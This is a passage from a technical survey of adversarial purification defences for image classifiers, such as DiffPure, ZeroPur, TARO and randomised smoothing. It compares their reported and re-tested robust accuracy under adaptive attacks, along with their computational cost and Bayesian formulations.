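For example, Yang and colleagues assume that people can still recognise a digit when each pixel changes by up to about 0.33. If the autoencoder reproduces the digit to within 0.13, the guarantee covers attacks of up to 0.1, including those chosen with full knowledge of the purifier. Reconstruction quality matters because an autoencoder with an error of 0.33 would give no guarantee.

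No real classifier agrees with people on every decoded picture, and the search may not find a correction with a low enough error. Yang and colleagues therefore approximate the ideal by training the classifier together with a variational autoencoder, which represents each image by a probability distribution over codes z. They purify an image by adjusting it to raise the evidence lower bound, a lower limit on the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the image:

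E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for image x. The first term, an average over this distribution, rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises codes that are improbable under p(z), a standard normal distribution. The bound thus combines the reconstruction error from the theory with a preference for probable codes, where Yang and colleagues expect the classifier and the decoder to agree more often. The search uses steps of fixed size and a limited budget, as SOAP's does, but it starts from a random correction.

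### Other things to optimise

Defense-GAN, introduced by Pouya Samangouei, Maya Kabkab and Rama Chellappa in 2018, searches for a code instead of a correction. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G learns to turn random codes into realistic images. After training on clean images, the generator stays fixed. For each new input, gradient descent looks for the code that minimises

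‖G(z) − x′‖²

and the classifier receives G(z) in place of the original image. All of the learning happens beforehand, but every input still requires its own search. A learned generator is therefore no obstacle to calling a method test-time optimisation.

SOAP must return an image close to x′, whereas Defense-GAN must return one that its generator can produce. A generator that has learned only natural digits should be unable to reproduce the perturbation, but it may also miss unusual features of a genuine digit. When Shi and colleagues ran Defense-GAN on digits with a convolutional classifier, accuracy was between 90.3% and 95.8% under four attacks on the classifier. Accuracy on clean digits was 95.9%, compared with 99.2% for the classifier alone. They could not reproduce the higher figures from the original Defense-GAN paper, even with the same architecture, and they report that the method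 did not work on CIFAR-10.

At the other extreme, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) use no model in *ZeroPur* except the classifier they want to protect. They noticed that blurring an attacked image tends to move the features the classifier computes back towards those of the clean image. Blurring also destroys detail, so ZeroPur uses the blurred image only as a guide. The first stage takes ten small steps that make the image's features more similar to those of its blurred copy, and blurs the result again after each step. The second stage returns to the original input and takes 50 steps that move its features in the direction the first stage found. A penalty on changes to the features keeps clean images from moving too far.

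Liu and colleagues measured the contribution of each stage with AutoAttack, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet:

| Treatment | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur only | 76.4% | 29.9% | 71.3% | 60.4% |
| First stage only | 49.6% | 58.8% | 63.4% | 65.7% |
| Both stages | 92.6% | 69.6% | 71.9% | 67.1% |

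On CIFAR-10, ZeroPur's first stage alone badly damages clean images, and the second repairs almost all of that damage. On ImageNet, a plain blur comes within seven points of the full method, which suggests that these perturbations were already fragile. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 40% when the attacker ran the purifier but left it out of the gradient calculation, a common approximation. It stayed at about 70% with a classifier that Liu and colleagues had trained on heavily altered images. Although ZeroPur needs no training, its success depends heavily on the classifier's training.

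ZeroPur sets its budget at 1.25 times the attacker's budget, which a defender would have to guess. Against attacks of size 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 34.7% with a budget half the size of the attack, 70.3% with an equal budget and 66.0% with double. As with SOAP, guessing too high lowers accuracy much less than guessing too low. When purification failed, the first stage had often moved the image in the wrong direction, and the second stage continued in that direction.

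Diffusion models can provide another guide. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, compare what a pretrained diffusion model makes of the same image at different noise levels. In the version with two levels, TARO adds a little noise to one copy of the current image and more noise to another, and the model estimates the clean image from each. The fine estimate, from the less noisy copy, tends to keep more of both the detail and the perturbation than the coarse one. TARO combines them into a target:

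target = coarse + γ · (fine − coarse)

It then moves the image towards this target and repeats the process, 20 times in the main CIFAR-10 tests. If γ is between 0 and 1, the target lies between the two estimates. Wesego and Rooshenas usually set γ to 1.4, which exaggerates the difference between the coarse estimate and the fine one. For example, if a pixel is 0.50 in the coarse estimate and 0.60 in the fine one, its target is 0.64.

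When γ is 1, the coarse estimate cancels out, so that setting measures how well a single noise level performs. Combining noise levels added little against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 85.9% with γ at 1 and 87.0% with γ at 1.5, a difference smaller than the variation between trials. It helped more against ℓ2 attacks, raising accuracy from 63.4% to 69.3%. A penalty on disagreement between the two estimates gave the largest gain, raising that 69.3% to 89%. Even with γ at 1, the penalty brought accuracy to 85.3%, so searching for images on which the noise levels agree seems to work better against ℓ2 attacks than exaggerating their differences.

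In the main ℓ∞ test, TARO reached 88.3% robust accuracy and 93.4% clean accuracy, but the attack used only an approximate gradient through the 20 steps. When Wesego and Rooshenas let the attack use the gradient through the whole process, robust accuracy dropped to 71.1%. Score-Opt-O, an earlier method that uses one noise level at a time, scored 65.0% in the main test and 74.2% in the fuller one. TARO therefore lost its 23-point lead, although its deficit in the fuller test was only four of 128 images. A hybrid version kept 87.5% robust accuracy by using a separate model of adversarial perturbations, which the defender has to train on attacked images.

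CLIPure has the same problem. Wesego and Rooshenas found that its reported 91.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero once the attack could follow gradients through CLIPure's search for a better embedding.

### The cost of each prediction

Croce and colleagues found that SOAP took 518 times as long as the classifier alone, although Shi and colleagues describe its extra computation at prediction time as "practically negligible per sample". With label consistency, each of the five steps processes two versions of the image, and SOAP repeats the loop for eleven budgets. This requires 5 × 2 × 11 = 110 forward passes and 110 backward passes, plus one forward pass for the final prediction. Most of this computation comes from searching for a budget. With a single fixed budget, SOAP would need only ten passes in each direction before the final prediction.

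Croce and colleagues also timed a pretrained purifier, a 2021 method by Yoon, Hwang and Lee that makes a fixed number of updates with a score network. It uses 200 forward passes of that network and ten of the classifier, and took 176 times as long as the classifier alone. DiffPure's times on CIFAR-10 give a similar ratio. SOAP's ratio was therefore about three times as high as those of the other two methods. These ratios are only a rough guide, since the same purifier has a higher ratio when the classifier is small.

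| Method | Work for each image | Reported or estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| SOAP, CIFAR-10 | 110 forward and 110 backward passes, plus the prediction | 518 times the classifier alone |
| Yoon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 200 passes of the score network and 10 of the classifier | 176 times the classifier alone |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 100 denoising steps | 10.6 seconds, about 180 times the classifier alone |
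| ZeroPur, CIFAR-10 | 60 steps through the classifier | 0.03 seconds (ResNet-18) or 0.25 seconds (Wide-ResNet-28) |
| ZeroPur, ImageNet | 60 steps through the classifier | 0.5 seconds |
| TARO, CIFAR-10 | 20 steps at two noise levels, repeated 20 times | About 0.9 seconds |

The times in seconds come from different graphics processors, so small differences between them mean little. TARO's figure is an estimate based on the 1.38 seconds that Wesego and Rooshenas report for five steps on a batch of 128 images. Their main tests used 20 steps and averaged over 20 random runs, which multiplies the work by 80. A single image processed alone would probably take longer than the average per image in a batch, because a graphics processor handles large batches more efficiently.

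Fitting a correction to each input can be faster than using a pretrained purifier. On ImageNet photographs, ZeroPur is much faster than DiffPure, though slower than the single-step purifier of Lei and colleagues. Purification time depends on the size of the network that a method runs at each step and on the number of steps.

SOAP shifts some computation from training to prediction. It adds only an auxiliary task to ordinary training, and Shi and colleagues found that this took much less time than adversarial training with PGD. But SOAP repeats its search for every image, so the total time saved shrinks as the number of predictions grows.

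## Do purifiers still work when the attacker knows about them?

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, because a better attack might have fooled the model on more images. A purifier can make an attack fail by giving the attacker poor gradients, so the defence looks robust even though the system is no safer.

Purifiers can interfere with gradient-based attacks in several ways. Some round or clip pixel values, and the gradient of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere. Others run hundreds of steps, so the gradient through them may vanish or explode, and storing every step can take more memory than a GPU has. Random purifiers give a different gradient on every run. The purifier of Alfarra and colleagues makes the classifier more confident in its own prediction, which flattens the loss that PGD maximizes.

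### Approximating gradients and averaging over randomness

Evaluators rely on two standard tools, which Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2017 and 2018. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with purifiers that have no usable gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient an attacker wants is

Jᵀ · ∇L(f(x̂))

where x̂ is the purified image, ∇L(f(x̂)) is the gradient of the classifier's loss at that image, and J is a matrix describing how each pixel of x̂ responds to each pixel of the input. BPDA runs the real purifier to obtain x̂ but replaces J with the matrix of a simpler function. The usual choice is the identity, which assumes that small changes to the input pass through the purifier unchanged. This works well for a purifier that rounds each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels, because the rounded image follows the input closely even though its gradient is zero.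 It works badly for a purifier that removes most small changes and keeps a few, since the identity can't tell the attacker which ones survive.

Attackers can use expectation over transformation (EOT) against a randomized purifier. They run the purifier several times on the same input and average the gradients, looking for a perturbation that works against most of the random draws.

### Nine defences tested again

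Croce and colleagues used these tools in 2022 to re-test nine published defences that adapt at prediction time. Two of them adjust the model and seven purify the input. The seven include SOAP, the purifiers of Alfarra and of Yoon, and four methods from 2021 by Qian, Hwang, Mao and Wu, each with colleagues. For each defence, Croce and colleagues looked for the attack that suited it best. They also measured the robust accuracy of the classifier alone. These are the results for the purifiers on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

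| Purifier | Originally reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Yoon | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Qian | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Hwang | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Mao | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Wu | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Alfarra | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

All the originally reported figures were too high. When adversarial training had already made the classifier fairly robust, the purifier made no difference or made the system slightly worse. Yoon's method gave the largest real gain, from 0% to 33.7%, less than half the gain first reported.

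SOAP's original robust accuracy of 51.0% came from a single-step attack on the classifier alone. This attack often did more damage than PGD, which should be stronger, and that was a warning sign. Croce and colleagues combined BPDA with gradients from the intermediate images that SOAP produces, and this removed nearly all of its robustness.

Some of the errors came from AutoAttack, which returns the original image when it fails to fool a classifier. Researchers who ran it on a robust classifier and passed the results to the purified system were therefore testing the purifier largely on clean images. For one of the two defences that adjust the model, this procedure gave an accuracy of 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues gave the purified system the perturbed images instead, including those that had failed to fool the classifier, accuracy was 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% of the classifier alone.

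### DiffPure's score since 2022

DiffPure is harder to test because its purification process is random and has many steps. Nie and colleagues attacked the whole pipeline with AutoAttack, using the adjoint method to compute gradients. The adjoint method saves memory by solving a second equation backwards through the purification process instead of storing each step, but its gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solver.

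In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the adjoint method with exact gradients through a shortened purifier, which had few enough denoising steps to fit in memory. They then tested the resulting images on the full purifier. With WRN-28-10, a mid-sized classifier, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.4% against adjoint gradients. With the exact gradients, it was 63.6% against AutoAttack and 46.8% against PGD with EOT.

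Lee and Kim also showed how misleading BPDA can be for diffusion purifiers. DiffPure scored 81.4% under BPDA, and so did worse against an attack with better gradients by about 35 points. They then tested GDMP, a 2022 variant that steers the denoising so that the result stays similar to the input:

| Version of GDMP | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
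| Steering by squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Steering by structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

The last version is by far the least robust, probably because keeping the image similar to the input also preserves the attack. A developer who relied on BPDA would choose this version, because it has the highest clean accuracy and seems about as robust as the others under that test.

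Li and colleagues went further in 2024 by computing the gradient through all of DiffPure's steps. They saved memory by recalculating intermediate results when needed instead of storing them. Their attack took 200 PGD steps, with 20 runs of the purifier at each step, and reduced robust accuracy to 45.8% on 512 images. Doubling the number of steps or runs changed that accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

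These figures are comparable only when they come from the same classifier. Lee and Kim measured 51.1% with a larger network, WRN-70-16, which Li and colleagues also use for CIFAR-10. The original result of 71.3%, which Li and colleagues list beside 51.1% and 45.8%, appears to come from the larger network as well. On that network, the result therefore falls from 71.3% to 51.1% and then to 45.8%. The second drop is less certain than the first, because with 512 images each figure has a sampling error of about two points.

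The lowest robust accuracy, 16.8%, comes from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which introduced an attacker who knows the exact random numbers that DiffPure will draw. For this attacker, the purifier is a deterministic function. Accuracy fell this far when the attacker knew both the noise that DiffPure adds and the noise in its denoising steps. Knowing only one of them did not help much.

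| Measurement of DiffPure, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues: AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 90.1% | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim: PGD with EOT, shortened purifier | 90.4% | 51.1% |
| Li and colleagues: PGD with EOT, full gradients | 90.5% | 45.8% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*: known random draws | 85.9% | 16.8% |

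The clean accuracy in the last row is over four points lower, so that test used a somewhat different system. The random draws may therefore not be the only cause of the drop from 45.8% to 16.8%.

### How much would a real attacker know?

An attacker could not normally know the random draws. A company that runs DiffPure on its own server, for example, can draw fresh noise after each image arrives. Croce and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker knows everything about a defence except the state of its random number generator. They fix the random numbers only as a diagnostic.

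There are exceptions. Developers often fix the random seed to make results reproducible, and anyone with a copy of the software could then reproduce the draws. An attacker who controls the device on which the purifier runs could read them directly. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly doesn't need to know the draws. If a perturbed image gets the right prediction on 80% of draws, ten submissions have an 89% chance of producing at least one error. Accuracy on a single draw therefore overstates the protection for a service that accepts unlimited attempts. The 16.8% figure is too pessimistic for a well-run server, but it is a reasonable warning for downloadable software.

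Many attackers know much less than this. Li and colleagues tested DiffPure on photographs of house numbers against four attacks that use no gradients from the purifier. Three only query the system, and the fourth reuses images that fooled the unprotected classifier. DiffPure's accuracy averaged 92.2% against these attacks, only slightly below its 93.9% on clean images.

That protection depends on the attacker failing to guess what kind of defence is in place. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues prepared attacks against one short diffusion purifier and tried the same images, unchanged, on eight others. These were two blurring filters, JPEG compression and five diffusion methods, including DiffPure. With a perturbation budget of only 4/255, the attacks fooled them on average 80.4% of the time, on photographs that all the systems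 had classified correctly. The attacker did know the classifier, the same standard ResNet-50 throughout. But keeping the purifier secret provided little protection, because the attacker could prepare the images using a similar, publicly available one.

### Compression and hidden randomness

DiffPure loses much of its accuracy when the attacker knows its random draws, but it keeps some. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) separate robust accuracy into two parts. The first is the accuracy that remains when the attacker knows the draws, which they regard as genuine robustness. The second is the extra accuracy the defender gains because the attacker has to prepare the attack without knowing which draws the defense will use.

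In their own CIFAR-10 test, robust accuracy was 71.9% under ordinary PGD, 59.3% with EOT and 23.7% when the attacker knew the random draws. The last figure is fairly close to the 16.8% in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, although the two tests were separate. Liu and Wei conclude that most of DiffPure's reported robustness came from randomness. Their comparison probably overstates this share, because Li and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to 45.8% without knowing the draws. Measured from 45.8%, randomness accounts for about half of the robustness.

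The random draws have a large effect on the purified image. Liu and Wei applied small random perturbations of length about 1.0 and measured how far the purified images spread around their centre. The average distance was 3.3 with fresh noise on each run and 0.24 with the same noise on every run. The purifier therefore shrinks the attacker's changes to about a quarter of their size and then adds a much larger random shift.

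This also explains why EOT falls short. It finds a perturbation that works reasonably well on average across random draws, but the purifier uses one particular draw on the image. Liu and Wei compared EOT's perturbations with those of an attacker who knew the draw, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Without EOT, perturbations prepared for different draws had a similarity of 0.08. Robust accuracy was lower the closer an attack came to the direction found by the attacker who knew the draw. But all the attacks without that knowledge had similarities below 0.2, so these data don't show how quickly robustness would disappear if an attacker got halfway to that direction.

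The genuine part of the robustness comes from the shrinking, which Liu and Wei call compression. For fixed random draws, a small perturbation η of size ε changes the purified image approximately as follows:

π(x + εη) ≈ π(x) + εJη

The first term is the purified version of the clean image, and the second is what remains of the attack. If purification shrinks an attack of 8/255 to 23% of its size, the effect is roughly that of a 1.8/255 attack, which an undefended classifier can withstand on some images.

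Liu and Wei tested this idea by measuring the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on each purified image. From these sizes and the average compression, they predicted the robust accuracy of three versions of the purifier without attacking any of them:

| Purifier, with known draws | Perturbation remaining | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising only, no noise added first | 20% | 40.9% | 34.9% |
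| Standard DiffPure | 23% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Deterministic denoising (DDIM) | 28% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions give the right order and roughly the right sizes. A small difference in compression matters a lot because many images have thresholds in this range. The evidence covers only one data set of small images, and the corresponding predictions for ImageNet have yet to be tested.

Compression arises because the denoising steps pull an image towards images that are more probable under the model. In a simplified case where the data follow a normal distribution, each step multiplies a perturbation by 1 − h/v, where h is the step size and v is the variance of the data in that direction. With h = 0.1, a perturbation along a direction with variance 1 keeps 90% of its size after one step and 59% after five. With variance 0.2, it keeps 50% after one step and 3% after five. Purification therefore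 removes changes that are unusual in natural images and mostly preserves changes that resemble natural variation. An attacker with accurate gradients can concentrate on the changes that survive, whereas BPDA with the identity treats all changes as equally likely to survive.

### A purifier without randomness

If hidden randomness inflates the score, a purifier without any would be easier to trust. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, proposed one in February 2026. For each input, PurSAMERE searches nearby for an image that a denoising model can reconstruct well after the addition of noise. It minimises

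R(x) = (1/σ²) · E‖x − D(x + σξ)‖²

where ξ is random noise, σ sets its strength and D is the model's estimate of the clean image. For small σ, this favours images at a local peak of the data distribution, where small changes in any direction make the image less probable. Since the denoising model is imperfect, R may also have narrow dips that don't correspond to real peaks. PurSAMERE avoids these by looking at the worst value of R close to each candidate, so that it settles in broad valleys.

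The noise samples in this calculation are the same on every run, so the same input always gives the same output. The method also requires changes to the classifier, which Hoang and colleagues train on both purified and ordinary images. It is slow because the search goes through 232 noise levels, computes two gradients at each and averages each gradient over four noise samples. This takes 1,856 forward and backward passes through the denoising model for a single image.

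The distance that the search may travel sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the results were as follows:

| Search radius (ℓ2) | Clean accuracy | Attack on the classifier only | BPDA attack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

When the attack ran for 200 steps instead of 20, accuracy was 67.9% on a subset of 1,000 images at the largest radius. The corresponding figures against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks were 66.9% and 63.9%. The attacker knew the purifier's fixed noise samples in all these tests, so none of this accuracy depends on hiding the noise from the attacker.

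PurSAMERE's robustness may depend on poor gradients. Every attack on the whole system used BPDA with the identity, which computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. Wang and colleagues describe this approximation as workable for purifiers without gradients but ineffective for diffusion purifiers, and Lee and Kim's results support them. PurSAMERE differs from DiffPure but uses the same kind of denoising model. It also aims to bring all the images in a neighbourhood to the same peak. If it succeeds, most small changes to the input have almost no effect on the output, whereas the identity assumes that the output changes as much as the input. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 200 does little to correct a gradient that points the wrong way.

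Part of BPDA's weakness against DiffPure comes from the random draws, and PurSAMERE makes none, which counts in its favour. When Liu and Wei fixed the draws of a diffusion purifier on ImageNet, BPDA reduced its accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%, so the approximation has some effect against a denoising model. But it can fail badly with other kinds of purifier too. DISCO, which predicts clean pixel colours without a diffusion model, kept 47.2% accuracy when Lee and Kim attacked it with BPDA, but 0% when they used its real gradient.

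PurSAMERE's 69.1% is therefore best read as an upper limit on its robustness, which may be far lower. Hoang and colleagues compare its 67.9% with 42.2% for DiffPure and 47.7% for ADBM, and label all three as BPDA results. But the two lower figures come from Li and colleagues, who used full gradients, so PurSAMERE faced a weaker test than the other two. A fair comparison would require attacking PurSAMERE through its own search, either in full or with fewer noise levels.

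### A guarantee from many noisy copies

Randomised smoothing comes with a proven limit on what any attack can do, so its guarantee doesn't depend on testing it against a strong enough attack. In the version that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, the defender makes many copies of an image, adds separate Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and classifies them all. The prediction is the class assigned to the most copies.

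A small perturbation can change the vote only gradually, because it shifts the cloud of noisy copies by a short distance and the old and new clouds still overlap. Suppose that a class would receive a share p of the votes, with p above one half. After a perturbation of ℓ2 length r, its share is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, a perturbation of length 0.1 can reduce the share to no less than 81%. The class keeps its majority as long as r is below

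R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

which is 0.32 in this example. This radius is the certificate. It holds for every perturbation of that length, including those from an attacker with perfect knowledge of the model, because the proof makes no use of gradients. It guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so a wrong prediction can have a certificate too.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which keeps p low. To raise p, Hadi Salman and colleagues put a denoiser in front of the classifier in 2020, and Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser in 2022. The proof treats the denoiser and classifier as a single function and holds for any such function, so a better denoiser can increase the radius without invalidating the guarantee.

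DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting adds noise equivalent to σ ≈ 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a defender could certify a prediction by running DiffPure many times and taking a vote. But the defender can only estimate p, the probability that a run returns the winning class, from a limited number of votes. If 1,000 votes all agree, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.42. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about four times that radius.

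To certify that length with 1,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be about 0.71, enough noise to obscure most small photographs. The radius grows slowly with extra votes. At σ = 0.17, going from 1,000 to 100,000 unanimous votes would raise it from 0.42 to 0.65. Even 1,000 runs, one after another, would take almost three hours at DiffPure's original 10.6 seconds per image. Li and colleagues describe the computation needed for sampling as the main obstacle to using randomised smoothing in practice.

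The vote also needs fresh noise. The certificate describes the share of votes over all possible noise draws, but a deployed system uses only a sample of them. An attacker who knew that sample in advance could look for a perturbation that changes the result for that sample, though this should become harder as the number of votes grows.

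## What changes when the clean input is treated as unknown?

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input without estimating which of them might be the original. Arce and colleagues also average predictions over many candidates, but they weight each candidate by the probability that it was the clean input. To calculate these probabilities, the defender needs a model of what the attacker does.

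### The hidden input and the channel

In this model, a clean input x comes from a distribution p(x | φ), where the parameters φ describe what inputs normally look like. Its label y follows the predictive model p(y | x, θ). The adversarial channel p(x′ | x, θ) turns x into x′, and the defender observes only x′. The label depends on x and not on x′, because altering a photograph of a panda does not change which animal was photographed. Training on clean data D gives a posterior distribution p(θ, φ | D), which describes how probable different parameter settings are given the data.

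The channel contains the defender's assumptions about the attacker. The simplest one adds Gaussian noise to x and ignores the predictive model. A channel based on a one-step attack is

x′ = x + ε · g(x, θ) + η

Here g is the gradient of the model's loss, rescaled to length 1, ε is the size of the attack, and η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The gradient requires a label, and Arce and colleagues use the model's own prediction when the true label is unavailable. The noise represents uncertainty about the attack. It also gives the channel a density that the defender can compute:

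p(x′ | x, θ) ∝ exp( −‖x′ − x − ε · g(x, θ)‖² / 2σ² )

To assess a candidate x, the defender attacks it and measures how far the result lies from x′. A channel can also mix several attacks with plain noise. Arce and colleagues use one such mixture for training, with a weight of 40% on plain noise and 60% on attacks. In a purifier, the weight on plain noise would be the prior probability that nobody attacked the input.

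Bayes' rule combines these parts:

p(x, θ, φ | x′, D) = p(x′ | x, θ) · p(x | φ) · p(θ, φ | D) / p(x′ | D)

The exact prediction is the average of p(y | x, θ) over this distribution. If E is an average over parameters from p(θ, φ | D) and clean inputs from p(x | φ), then

p(y | x′, D) = E[ p(x′ | x, θ) · p(y | x, θ) ] / E[ p(x′ | x, θ) ]

Every pair of clean input and parameter setting contributes its own prediction, in proportion to the density of x′ under that pair.

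### Two formulas that a computer can evaluate

Nobody can compute these averages exactly for a neural network. Arce and colleagues replace the posterior with S parameter samples θ₁, …, θ_S, and p(x | φ) with N training inputs x₁, …, x_N. The defender then acts as if the clean input were one of the stored training inputs. For each parameter sample s, there are two quantities to calculate:

L_s = Σᵢ p(x′ | xᵢ, θ_s)

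p̂_s = Σᵢ p(x′ | xᵢ, θ_s) · p(y | xᵢ, θ_s) / L_s

The purified prediction p̂_s is what sample s predicts after averaging over the possible clean inputs. L_s is the marginal likelihood of x′ under that sample, apart from a constant factor of 1/N. The two purifiers combine them as follows:

onPure = Σ L_s · p̂_s / Σ L_s

offPure = (1/S) · Σ p̂_s

The onPure formula follows directly from the exact prediction. To get offPure, Arce and colleagues also assume that x′ provides almost no information about the parameters, so that p(θ, φ | x′, D) ≈ p(θ, φ | D). This assumption can fail even though x′ is a single unlabelled input and the training set may contain thousands of labelled ones. An image has hundreds of pixel values, so if the channel depends on θ, the density of x′ can differ enormously between parameter samples.

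Both formulas run the network only on training inputs, not on x′, and use x′ to weight the resulting predictions. If the network classifies its training inputs correctly, both purifiers behave much like a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the channel to measure distance. An attacker gains nothing by pushing x′ across the network's decision boundary unless the change also shifts weight to training inputs of another class.

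### A worked example

Suppose there are two training inputs, two parameter samples and two classes, A and B. The third and fourth columns of the table are given, and the last two follow from the formulas.

| Parameter sample | Training input | Density of x′ | Probability of A | Weight in offPure | Weight in onPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | x₁ | 0.80 | 0.9 | 40% | 72.7% |
| θ₁ | x₂ | 0.20 | 0.3 | 10% | 18.2% |
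| θ₂ | x₁ | 0.01 | 0.8 | 5% | 0.9% |
| θ₂ | x₂ | 0.09 | 0.1 | 45% | 8.2% |

Under θ₁, the densities add up to L₁ = 1.0, and the purified probability of A is

p̂₁ = (0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.3) / 1.0 = 0.78

Under θ₂, they add up to only L₂ = 0.10, and

p̂₂ = (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.1) / 0.10 = 0.17

offPure takes the plain average, (0.78 + 0.17) / 2 = 0.475, and so predicts class B. onPure gives θ₁ ten times the weight of θ₂, which leads to (1.0 × 0.78 + 0.10 × 0.17) / 1.1 ≈ 0.72 and a prediction of class A.

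The difference comes mostly from the last row, where the pair has the largest weight in offPure even though its density is about a ninth of that in the first row. offPure rescales the densities within each parameter sample, which preserves the nine-to-one ratio of x₂'s density to x₁'s under θ₂ but discards the fact that both are improbable.

Reweighting helps only if the channel resembles the real attack. OnPure has a lower NLL than offPure if the true class is A (0.32 versus 0.74), but a higher one if it is B (1.29 versus 0.64).

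### When onPure and offPure coincide

The formulas imply an exact expression for the gap between the two predictions:

onPure − offPure = Cov(L, p̂) / L̄

Cov(L, p̂) is the covariance of L_s and p̂_s across the parameter samples, and L̄ is the mean of L_s. In the example, the covariance is 0.137 and the mean is 0.55, so the gap is 0.137 / 0.55 ≈ 0.25. The gap disappears if all the samples make the same purified prediction, if their likelihoods are equal, or if the likelihoods and predictions are uncorrelated.

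When the channel adds plain Gaussian noise, the density of x′ depends only on its distance from each training input, which is the same for every θ_s. The likelihoods L_s are therefore equal, onPure's weights all become 1/S, and the two formulas give identical predictions. The same holds for any other channel that does not depend on θ. In the exact model, a small difference could remain because x′ might still provide information about φ, but the practical formulas remove this difference by fixing the distribution of clean inputs in advance.

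Any difference measured between onPure and offPure must therefore come either from using a channel that depends on θ or from something outside the formulas, such as separate random choices of training inputs.

It is debatable whether the channel should depend on θ. In the model, θ is the unknown setting that governs the true labels, and the parameter samples are guesses at it. An attacker with full access to the system would see all these samples and normally attack their averaged prediction. Unless the attacker also knows the true label, the attack gives no information about which sample is closest to the true θ. A channel that simulates a separate attack on each θ_s would then favour samples whose simulated attacks happen to resemble the observed input. The dependence makes more sense if the attacker obtained a single network similar to one of the samples.

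### Ordinary purification keeps one candidate

Arce and colleagues describe most existing purifiers as approximations that replace the distribution over clean inputs with a single restored input x̂. The prediction is then p(y | x̂, θ), as if x̂ were certainly the original input. In the worked example, a purifier that kept only the most probable training input would predict class A with a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.78 under θ₁, and 0.1 instead of 0.17 under θ₂.

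The loss of uncertainty can be much greater in regression. Arce and colleagues analyse a linear model in which x is normal with mean zero, x′ equals x plus normal noise (after an optional rescaling), and y is normal with mean θx. Suppose that x has variance 1, the channel noise has variance 0.25, and y has variance 0.1 around its mean. Training has given θ a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.01. After observing x′ = 1, the defender's distribution for x has mean 0.8 and variance 0.2. Both approaches predict a mean of 1.6 for y, but their variances differ:

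| Method | Variance of the prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Only x̂ = 0.8 | 0.1 + 0.8² × 0.01 = 0.106 | 0.33 |
| All possible x | 0.106 + 0.2 × (2² + 0.01) = 0.908 | 0.95 |

An outcome of 2.6 lies about three standard deviations from the mean with the first method and about one with the second. All of the extra uncertainty comes from x. The channel in this example does not depend on θ, so onPure would have no advantage over offPure.

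Diffusion purifiers are less easily described as producing a single restored input. Li and colleagues write the reverse process as a draw from p(x | xₜ), the distribution of clean images given a noised one. DiffPure's output is then one random draw, and averaging the classifier's predictions over many runs would restore some of the missing uncertainty. The noise in that distribution is what the defender added. *LoRID* (2024) makes this explicit by treating noising as a Gaussian channel and purification as reconstructing the channel's input. But if the image was attacked, that input is x′, so even a perfect reconstruction would return the attacked image. Purification succeeds when the diffusion model assigns a clean image a higher probability than x′, although the channel does not model an attacker.

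*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same reasoning to text. An ideal Bayesian purifier would sample sentences according to how probable they are in ordinary language and how well they fit the noisy text. It would tend to restore common phrases and remove the strange strings that attackers append to a request. But according to the paper, a language model used as a purifier need not sample from this ideal distribution. The variation across repeated runs may therefore be larger or smaller than the real uncertainty about the clean input.

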